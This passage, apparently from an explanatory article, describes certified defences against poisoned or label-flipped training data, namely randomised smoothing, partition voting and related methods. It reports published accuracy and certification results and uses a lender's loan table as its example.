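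Mesterharm and colleagues suggest giving all columns that depend on one another to the same model, so that an error in one column doesn't affect several votes. A lender could do the same with all the columns from one supplier. If a credit bureau provides five attributes and one model uses all five, a fault at the bureau changes one vote instead of up to five.

### Certificates against flipped labels

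An attacker who can only flip labels has fewer options, so a certificate can cover more corrupted rows. One defence against such attacks is randomised smoothing. In principle, the lender makes many copies of the table, flips each label in each copy with a fixed probability, trains a model on every copy and takes the majority prediction. Because the labels are already randomised, one more flip by an attacker makes only a small difference to which sets of labels come up.

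For example, suppose the lender flips each label with a probability of 40%, and 80% of the models vote to approve an applicant. One flip by an attacker can lower this share to 70% at worst. Four flips can lower it to 50.4%, which is still a majority, but five can lower it to 49.4%, so the certificate covers four flips. A probability closer to 50% would make each of the attacker's flips matter less, but the models would also learn less from the labels.

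Rosenfeld and colleagues introduced this defence in 2020. According to Levine and Feizi, they used linear classifiers so that they could calculate the result of the vote directly instead of training thousands of models. On handwritten digits, the defence was less than 60% accurate and couldn't certify most images against even 200 flipped labels (0.3% of the total).

Levine and Feizi did better with a version of partition voting in which each model sees the attribute values of every row but the labels of only one group. The groups don't depend on the labels, so a flip affects one model instead of two. The method correctly classified at least half of the digits with a certificate against 645 flips (1.1% of the labels), and its accuracy was 93.9%. On CIFAR-10, it certified at least half of the images against 392 flips (0.8%), compared with 175 for smoothing, and its accuracy was 89.0%.

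A specialised version came close to one half when the task was only to tell ones from sevens. It certified every correct prediction against 5,952 flips among 13,007 labels, or 46%, with an accuracy of 95.5%. This probably worked because ones and sevens form two distinct clusters even without labels. The labels are then needed only to identify which cluster is which, and a bare majority of correct labels is enough. Borrowers who repay and borrowers who default don't form such distinct clusters, so a similar result is unlikely for a loan table.

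The lower bounds that Gupta and colleagues calculated for linear classifiers aren't certificates of this kind, because fewer flips may change an ordinarily trained model's predictions.

### What a missing certificate means

An attack may be impossible even if a method can't certify the prediction, because most methods overestimate what the attacker can do in order to keep the calculation manageable. Antidote has a fast version that merges many possible tables into one description and a slower version that keeps them separate. On black-and-white images of ones and sevens, with 64 false rows allowed, the fast version certified 15 of 100 predictions and the slower one certified 52. At least 37 predictions were therefore safe even though the fast version couldn't prove it.

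The gap was wider for nearest neighbours. On the motion-sensor data, with 97 false rows allowed, one older method certified none of the predictions, while Li and colleagues certified 71.8% of them. The older method also certified none on the letters, but there 94.4% of the predictions could change. A certification rate of zero therefore doesn't show whether most predictions are safe.

Partition voting's certificate is also conservative, but for a different reason. In the vote of 35 to 15, it covers only nine or ten changes because each false row could flip the vote of the model trained on its group. In practice, one odd loan among 200 will often leave that model's vote unchanged, so a real attack could need far more rows.

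Li and colleagues' method can settle some of these cases because it searches for counterexamples as well as proofs. A counterexample is a specific set of rows whose removal changes the prediction. Those rows may all be genuine, so the lender has to check them, as it would when an applicant contests a decision.
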